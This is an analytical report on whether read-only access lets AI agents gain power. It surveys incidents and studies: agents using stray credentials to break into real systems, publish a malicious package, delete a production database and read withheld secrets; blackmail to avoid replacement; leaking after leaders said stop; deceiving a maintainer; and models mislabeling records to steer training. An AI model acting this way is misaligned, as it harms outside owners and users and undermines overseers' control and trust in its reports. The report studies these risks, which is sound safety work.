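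This case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face several days earlier. It comes closer than most to showing what reading alone can do, because the agents made a working credential using only readable files and some calculation. They did not act on the server until they presented the token. Their access then spread to OpenAI's cloud systems, and agents that day read 956 secrets from the company's credential vault.

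By saving a secret where others can read it, an agent can therefore create a risk that continues after its run ends. Deleting the agent's accounts would not have removed this risk, because the key would still have worked.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software had flagged. This search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. (They don't include an incident in AISI's own testing, in which, as Anthropic's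 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, Mythos 5 had internet access on purpose.)

The four incidents comprised seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked for between about 10 and 34 hours. In every run, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. The task was to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

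Credentials contributed to each incident in a different way:

- Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials that it found inside the exercise. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to get into the company's live database.
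- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, in four separate runs. These runs extracted credentials and got access to several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, the model also deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's system, partly by reading credentials on an exposed web page. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.
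- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It got into an outside machine, found a password in a file there, and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

In the four incidents, no agent got everything it needed by reading files it had permission to read. The password file that Opus 4.6 found resembles the one in the software company's shared folder, but Opus 4.6 was already inside somebody else's machine by then. Mythos 5 had to publish something before it could read the security company's credentials.

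Anthropic initially described the three incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew this judgment after examining the models' behaviour more closely. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, they classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such evidence at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

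### What made the models stop

To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic replayed the transcripts up to a chosen point, altered what the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. Opus 4.7's behaviour changed a lot when it saw signs that it lacked authorization, but hardly at all when it saw signs that the company was real.

| What Anthropic added for Opus 4.7 | Only read from the real system | Wrote to it, scanned it or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
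|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice on the site stopped nearly all of the writing but left a fair amount of reading. Some of the reading was harmless browsing of public pages, so the figures don't prove that Opus 4.7 considered itself entitled to read private data. But they suggest that a warning that stops an agent from changing a system may not stop it from looking around. The percentages are consistent with about 48 replays per row, which would make the 2% a single replay.

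Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to recognize that it might be, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it still went ahead in around 45%, the same share as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

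Even a clear instruction became less effective after a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since then, it stopped in only 40%. A company that tells its agent at the start of a long job not to use any credentials it finds should therefore not assume that the agent will still follow that instruction hours later.

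Anthropic also built simulated exercises like the original ones to see how often its models would do something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, faking an identity or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use, because another AI system was trying to get the models to behave harmfully. In every harmful run, the model also correctly concluded that at least part of its situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, although Anthropic warns that even the ranking depends on details of the test. The results also don't measure the use of credentials in particular, since a model could do something severely harmful without finding any.

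### A warning from India

The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) covers an October 15 advisory from CERT-In, India's national cyber agency. During tests, AI agents had gone beyond their tasks, entered the live systems of Indian organizations and read business records, including personal and confidential data. None of the organizations had noticed, and CERT-In learned of the cases because the AI companies reported them voluntarily.

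The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that people had left in public code repositories and application settings, and through cloud roles with excessive permissions. Agents also found the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations, which fits GitGuardian's finding that leaked keys often keep working for years. An owner therefore can't assume that an exposed credential is safe just because one discovery of it caused no harm.

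CERT-In described harm that consisted of agents reading data, and mentioned no deleted files or altered systems. This makes its advisory especially relevant to read-only access, but the advisory is also the least detailed of the public accounts. CERT-In named no companies or models, gave no numbers, and did not say whether the agents had kept copies of the data. Some of its cases may be ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed.

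### Credentials in everyday work

Agents have also searched for credentials when nobody had asked them to attack anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several cases that occurred while Anthropic's staff were using early versions of the model in their work. In these cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. These included credentials for messaging services, the company's source code system and Anthropic's models.

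The model literally read the credentials, which were already in the memory. But because it could run its own code on the machine, it could see far more than the documents in a shared folder. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it often represented such actions as breaking the rules while taking them, so ignorance of the rules may not explain all of them.

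Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during this internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It considers the final version greatly improved, though not completely free of the tendency. It doesn't say how often the model searched for credentials. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before releasing it to staff, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in long sessions of real work.

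The best-known case outside an AI company happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The firm was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's systems when it hit a credentials problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it do so.

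The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway, the company that hosted its systems, accepted it for almost anything. The agent used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it, which took nine seconds. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup, and customers spent the next day without records of who was coming to collect their cars.

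Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that customers could not limit what a token did, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, though it wasn't obvious how to choose one. They agree that this token had far more power than it needed to manage web addresses. Railway later recovered all of the data, and it has since changed its system so that deletions requested by software, like those requested by people, can be undone for 48 hours.

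The PocketOS deletion is the clearest public example of an agent gaining power by reading a bearer secret, a credential that works for anyone who has it. The agent found the credential in a file that looked irrelevant to its task and used it to destroy the records of a whole business. The agent also had to be able to run commands and send requests to Railway, and Railway had to accept an immediate deletion without asking anyone to confirm it.

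Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Anthropic found in its own incidents that changing the wording of such questions changed the models' answers. The record of what the agent did is much more reliable, since Railway confirms the central facts.

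### Did any case begin with read-only access?

In every case with enough detail to judge, the agent could do more than read from the start. OpenAI's test agents had a command line and could install software, and Anthropic's had the means to attack other computers. Mythos Preview could run code on its users' machines, and the PocketOS agent could send commands over the internet. It is unclear from CERT-In's advisory what permissions the agents started with.

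The closest example in OpenAI's account of read-only access giving agents power involves a shared login that it called a "reader" credential. In June, agents used this login and a flaw in the package server to get administrator access, but the flaw mattered more than the login. Despite its name, the login also let agents write, and they had already been using it to leave notes for one another.

An older, less well-documented case may also be relevant. Crane notes that Cursor advertises a planning mode that limits an agent to read-only operations until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an order to stop, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. If that agent was supposed to be read-only, the restriction failed, so the case is evidence about faulty restrictions rather than about what an agent can do under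 working ones.

The absence of a pure case doesn't mean that read-only access is safe, because companies disclose incidents in which something went visibly wrong, and an agent that only reads leaves fewer signs. None of the Indian organizations detected the intrusions into their systems, nor had either of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30. A read-only agent that learned a password would be even harder to detect, unless the company logged what the agent read and somebody checked the log.

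Several steps in these attacks would have been possible for a much more restricted agent. Any agent that could browse the web could have found the 14 credentials. An agent that could also attach a credential to its web requests could have read the ten protected rows without changing anything. Its access would grow from one key to the next, as with the read-only key to the software company's backups.

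The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been far smaller if the agents had only been able to read. They could have collected exposed credentials and perhaps read some private data, but they could not have published the dataset that exposed the production secrets or taken over the machines that held the connector secret. Most of the publicly documented damage came from combining reading with at least one kind of action.

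### Ability and inclination

These cases are strong evidence that AI agents *can* recognize stray credentials and work out what they give access to. Criminals are already using this ability. The Hacker News mentions a case reported by Google in which human attackers who intended to steal credentials built and ran an agent-driven campaign that collected thousands of them in under six hours.

It is much less clear how often an agent would do this on its own initiative. Most of the agents in the disclosed incidents had instructions to break into something, and they ran without the safeguards companies use in their products. OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments that tested agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it gives to customers. With that setup, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of their earlier rate.

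Impossible tasks also seem to have led agents to use whatever access they could find. When the early version of Opus 4.6 lost its target, it tried to abandon its exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's exercise from the point where it lost its target, this time giving it an approved way to stop without a penalty if its environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. Mythos 5's final training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, and Anthropic now considers that omission a mistake.

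Both companies concluded that their agents had been trying to complete assigned tasks. That bears on whether the behaviour counts as power-seeking, but it is little reassurance to someone whose password was stolen. Mythos Preview and the PocketOS agent had ordinary tasks and still went after credentials that nobody had meant them to use. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming work, when a task could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

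Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from the real incidents. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from agents that had no accidental route to the internet, so dividing the seven runs by that total would give a misleadingly low rate. Anthropic was also looking only for incidents of similar or greater severity, so the count would leave out an agent that tried a stray key and failed. For PocketOS, nobody knows how many similar coding sessions there were, and people rarely post publicly about an agent that found a token and didn't use it.

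The most direct test of whether models are inclined to attack comes from Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic made the technical steps easy, so that success depended mainly on whether a model was willing to take them. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as a solution, which may have discouraged the production models. But the altered Opus 4.8 had the same instructions, so its training is the most likely reason that it attacked and the ordinary version did not.

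## Influence over people

An agent that can't get into a system may still be able to influence somebody who can. The software company's reviewing agent could influence the engineers who read its report, or a manager who tells them what to do.

### Informational power

In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five sources of one person's power over another: rewards, coercion, a legitimate position, expertise, and the other person's wish to be like them. Raven later added informational power, which comes from the content of what somebody says. A supervisor uses this power when she explains why another way of doing a job works better. A worker who understands the explanation will keep using the new method, even when nobody is watching and after forgetting who suggested it.

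Expert power depends on trust in the source. If an engineer makes a change because the agent is usually right, the agent has expert power over the code. If the engineer instead understands the agent's reasoning and finds it convincing, the agent has informational power. Coercion generally depends on surveillance, since whoever makes a threat has to know whether the other person gave in. Read access to a company's email could give an agent both a secret to threaten someone with and a way to check whether they gave in.

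| Route to influence | What the agent has to read | What it has to send |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Something a person wants to hide, and evidence of what that person controls | A threat that reaches that person |
| Tailored persuasion | Facts about the subject and about the listener | An argument, preferably in a conversation |
| Selective reporting | More of the evidence than its readers will check | Only the report or answer that people expect from it |

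Selective reporting is therefore open even to an agent that works from a sealed copy of the data and writes one report.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiments on coercion began with a test in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes. The model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values.

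In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study extended the idea to 16 models from several developers. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, each model worked for a fictional company, with a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the company's email that the company was abandoning this mission and would immediately replace the model, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The model could also write and send email. All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, gives rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

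The researchers deliberately made the choice artificial. They told the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. They acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. When they removed the threats to the model and its mission, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception, so knowing a damaging secret was rarely enough to lead to blackmail.

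The blackmail relied on both reading and sending email. By reading, the model learned that it had a problem, who could solve it and what he wanted to hide. If it hadn't read about the affair, it could have pleaded with the executive but not threatened him. It also needed to send email to use the secret privately. An agent that can only write a report could mention the affair there, but a secret loses most of its value for blackmail once other people have read it. Every model in the study could both read and send email, so the rates don't measure what a more restricted agent would do.

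Whether an agent has another way to raise its concerns also affects how often it resorts to blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes a study by Gomez that adapted the same scenario for 10 models. Giving the models an independent channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%.

Hryszko also ran a simplified version in which the model replied to the emails only once. In 200 trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5%, Grok-4 in 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 in 2.0% and GPT-4o in none. Adding a few sentences that described the model as a trusted colleague cut Gemini's rate to 19.0%. Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in 96% of Anthropic's trials, so these rates depend heavily on the details of the scenario and are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary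 work.

### What the newer models' scores mean

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. The longer *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less informative, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios similar to the test. In experiments, this kind of training lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour on separate tests, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

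Anthropic didn't train its later models on those scenarios, so their scores of zero are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This matched the best results from training on imitations of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved behaviour elsewhere.

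A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on the blackmail scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the blackmail emails activated Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is far below Opus 4's 96%, but it means that a score of zero can't rule out blackmail by a model that believes the situation is real.

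### An agent that could read a channel but not post in it

Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation that comes closer to read-only access. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Atlas raised this with its team and then with the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result. After the company published the result and some of the evidence disappeared, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a channel the company shared with other AI developers, but could not post there.

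Atlas's read-only setting stopped it from posting, but Jenny, a junior researcher, could post. Atlas gave her evidence that she would not have found on her own and kept her informed as outside researchers praised the result. When she decided to act, it drafted a question for her to post. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. The setting left Atlas free to influence a person who could post, much as someone with access to a file can pass it on to someone who has no permission to open it.

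Another AI model played Jenny and the other employees, so the simulation can't show how a real employee would respond. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this kind of coaching because they had no reliable way to count it. They did count direct leaks by the models themselves, running a revised scenario 20 times per model. Opus 4.7 leaked in three runs, and no other model leaked in more than one. Atlas's concern was legitimate, and Lynch and colleagues accept its internal complaints as reasonable. They object to what Atlas did after the leaders had told it to stop.

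### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, an agent tried to influence real people during a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in total across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It didn't have permission to add the code itself, so it researched the project's maintainers, who did, and used deception to try to pressure one of them into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

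The agent learned from its reading who controlled the project, which any agent with web access could have done. Everything that followed depended on its ability to contact people and post online. The agent also drew a wrong conclusion from its reading. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests that it chose the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task.

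AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real.

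Outside experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is not surprised by the behaviour: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, is more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, thinks the main failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

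Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the deception, which nobody had requested, though AISI hadn't forbidden it either. The model seems to have mattered as well as the conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing runs is fairer than comparing total actions, 17 against two, because most of Mythos 5's 17 came from one sustained effort.

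### Does knowing about a person help to persuade them?

An agent that reads someone's messages, or works out who wrote an anonymous post, could use what it learns to choose its arguments. Early results suggested that this would make the arguments more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential than messages it had not personalized.

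The most cited result on conversations comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports on 600 short debates among 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The information gave human debaters no detectable advantage.

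GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the personal information than without it (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, with P = 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information out-argued ordinary people, but it no longer establishes that the information was the reason.

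Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personalization more precisely in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. All three methods of personalization they tested used participants' existing opinions, and two also used details such as age and party. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points.

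Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence helped much more, raising the effect to 10.60 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and others, 2026), a later study of 18,978 conversations, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length, which suggests that much of AI's advantage came from producing more information faster.

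The two groups' results are compatible, because the corrected range from Salvi and colleagues is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The larger study gives a better estimate of that benefit, so basic personal details probably add little to a political argument. The agent's knowledge of the subject may matter more. An agent that has read every file in the shared folder can support each recommendation with a dozen details that no engineer remembers. Some of those details may be wrong, since the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

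These experiments did not test access to the most private information, such as a year of someone's email, which reveals much more about them than their age and political party. An agent that knows a manager is terrified of missing a deadline could present its preferred change as the quickest way to meet it, and none of these studies measured how well that would work. The small average benefit of personalization is also not evidence about blackmail, for which a single fact can be enough.

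### Choosing what to report

An agent can mislead its readers without writing anything false. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the agent has ten independent test results. Five results each double the odds that the program is safe, and the other five each halve them. An engineer who sees all ten should still think the program is 50% likely to be safe. If the agent reports only the five favourable results, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and the engineer will be 97% sure that the program is safe.

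An engineer who knew there had been ten tests could ask about the others, but readers often don't know how much the agent saw. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* raises a similar concern about medical advice. A chatbot merges its sources into a single account, which makes it harder for users to notice what is missing than if they were looking at a list of search results.

The best evidence that models adjust their answers to get a particular outcome comes from another experiment by Lynch and colleagues. They gave models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would help with mass surveillance. The models had to label each record by whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

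In one test, models could only read a record and pick one of two labels. When the prompt warned that developers would use records with one of these labels to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead warned that developers would train against the records labelled "compliant", the model was wrong in only 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records were the same each time, and some of the models' written reasoning cited the effect on training. The models used the labels to try to change how developers would train other models.

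Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might give more wrong labels on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mainly because it usually declined to give a usable label. An open refusal is much safer than a wrong label for people relying on the answer, because they know they didn't get one.

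A company could use the same method to check its own agent by giving it the same files several times, each time with a different stated purpose for the report. If the findings change with the purpose, the company has reason to distrust them.

### Systems that only observe and answer

Some researchers have proposed building advanced AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this kind of system, which they called an Oracle AI, in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. They considered isolating it physically, restricting its conversations and shaping its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who question it.

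In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with two parts. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. They want the system to have no goals and no preference about what people do with its answers, whereas an oracle might have goals of its own that its builders try to contain.

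One objection to both proposals is that an oracle's answers can change the events it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will. Suppose people ask an oracle how likely a bank is to fail. If it answers 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it answers 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%, so either answer would be accurate.

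Training the oracle to be accurate can make this worse. A common measure of a forecast's error is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When p matches the true chance, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.0099 for a forecast of 99%. An oracle whose only goal was to minimize its error could therefore make its expected error about nine times smaller by causing a bank run. It would also have a reason to withhold a flood warning that would get everyone to safety, if its forecast of deaths would then count as a mistake.

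Armstrong later proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. With a small probability ε, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed reward, so that

expected reward = ε × (expected score if hidden) + (1 − ε) × (fixed reward).

The oracle's answer affects its score only when the answer is hidden from depositors. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. For the bank, that forecast is 10% if depositors stay calm without one.

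This removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but an oracle rewarded this way can't answer every useful question. For example, a health department may want to know how many people will fall ill *after* it publishes a warning. The operators also have to prevent the oracle from influencing whether its answer stays hidden, and they have to be right that it pursues only this reward. Lynch and colleagues' models chose wrong labels because of the consequences, even though they got no reward for doing so.

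Armstrong has also suggested having the oracle choose from a short list of safe answers. This limits how much the oracle can communicate and rules out an elaborate argument. But the oracle can still choose the answer whose effects it prefers, as the labelling experiment showed with only two options.

Bengio and colleagues would instead remove the preference by training the Scientist AI to explain existing observations, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. In principle, the evidence and the question determine a single correct probability, so the AI could not choose an answer for its effects. This requires a precise question. In the bank example, "Will the bank fail?" has two self-consistent answers if the forecast can influence depositors, but "Would it fail if nobody saw this forecast?" has one. A real system would only approximate the correct probability, so its builders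 would have to check that its errors didn't consistently favour some outcome.

A Scientist AI could also have considerable influence without persuading anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high. The Scientist AI would still only observe and answer, but its answers would determine which actions other agents could take.

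## Does access to information belong in accounts of power-seeking?

People who worry about power-seeking AI usually think of agents that acquire money, computing power or control over machines. Reading gives an agent none of these directly. Only some definitions of power include what an agent knows, so two people can agree on everything a read-only agent did and still disagree about whether it gained power.

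### What the definitions count

Much of the debate goes back to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, who both argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure malaria can both do more if nobody switches them off. Bostrom called these goals convergent. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that information is one of the usual examples, along with self-preservation and resources. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such, but Tarsney considers information and resources clear ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. Joseph Carlsmith made power central in a 2022 report, where he argued that an agent pursuing the wrong objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps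 with almost anything.

On this informal view, information is obviously a source of power. The best-known mathematical definition leaves it out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use Markov decision processes, which are models in which the world is always in one of a list of states and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function R expresses a goal by giving each state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the most reward that an agent with this goal can expect if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Power is an average over many goals:

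POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has power 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

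Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where somebody can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the results beyond these finite models and to agents that don't always act optimally.

In the original model, the agent always knows which state it is in. Its policy gives an action for every state, and V\* assumes the best such policy, so observation can't add any power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks, agents can observe only part of the situation. They leave those tasks to future work, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

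### Four closed boxes

Suppose four closed boxes hold four different things, arranged at random. An agent needs one of the things to achieve its goal, and it may open one box. It succeeds one time in four if it has to guess, and every time if it can read labels on the boxes first. Reading the labels gives it no new actions, since it could already open any of the boxes.

On Turner and colleagues' definition, the labels don't affect the agent's power. The arrangement of the boxes is part of the state, and the best policy opens the right box in every state, so the agent has full power even if it has never seen a label. For the labels to affect power, the average has to start from the agent's belief about the state instead of the state itself. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) describes the usual model for this, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which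 the agent's observations tell it only part of the state. Its belief b assigns each state a probability, based on everything it has done and observed, and V\*(b) is the most reward it can expect given that belief. Averaged over the four possible goals, this value is 1/4 before the agent reads the labels and 1 afterwards.

Each of the first three labels the agent reads raises its average chance of success by 1/4. An agent that has read one label is certain to succeed if its goal needs the thing in that box, and otherwise has a one-in-three chance of picking the right box from the other three. Its average over the four goals is (1 + 3 × 1/3)/4 = 1/2. A second label raises this to 3/4 and a third to 1. The fourth adds nothing, because the agent can already work out what is in the last box.

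An agent that may not open any box fails however much it reads, and one that may open all four succeeds without reading. If it may open k boxes, from one to four, reading the labels raises its chance of success from k/4 to 1, so the labels help most when it may open only one. A read-only agent cannot open a box itself, but it can usually influence someone who can. For example, the software company's reviewing agent can write a report, and an engineer who acts on the report opens a box for it.

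Tarsney's definition, by contrast, counts reading the labels as a gain in power. It measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Before reading the labels, the agent can bring about only one lottery, a 25% chance of each thing, whichever box it opens. Afterwards it can bring about any lottery over the four things, because it can open the box it wants or choose a box at random with any odds it likes. Tarsney proves that when one set of lotteries extends another in every direction like this, an agent that maximizes expected utility and has any preference among the outcomes will choose the larger set. It will even take risks to get it. To read the labels, an agent that cares only about the thing its goal needs would accept any risk below 75% of being shut down with nothing.

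Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005, which does without goals altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to its later sensor readings S:

empowerment = the largest possible I(A; S)

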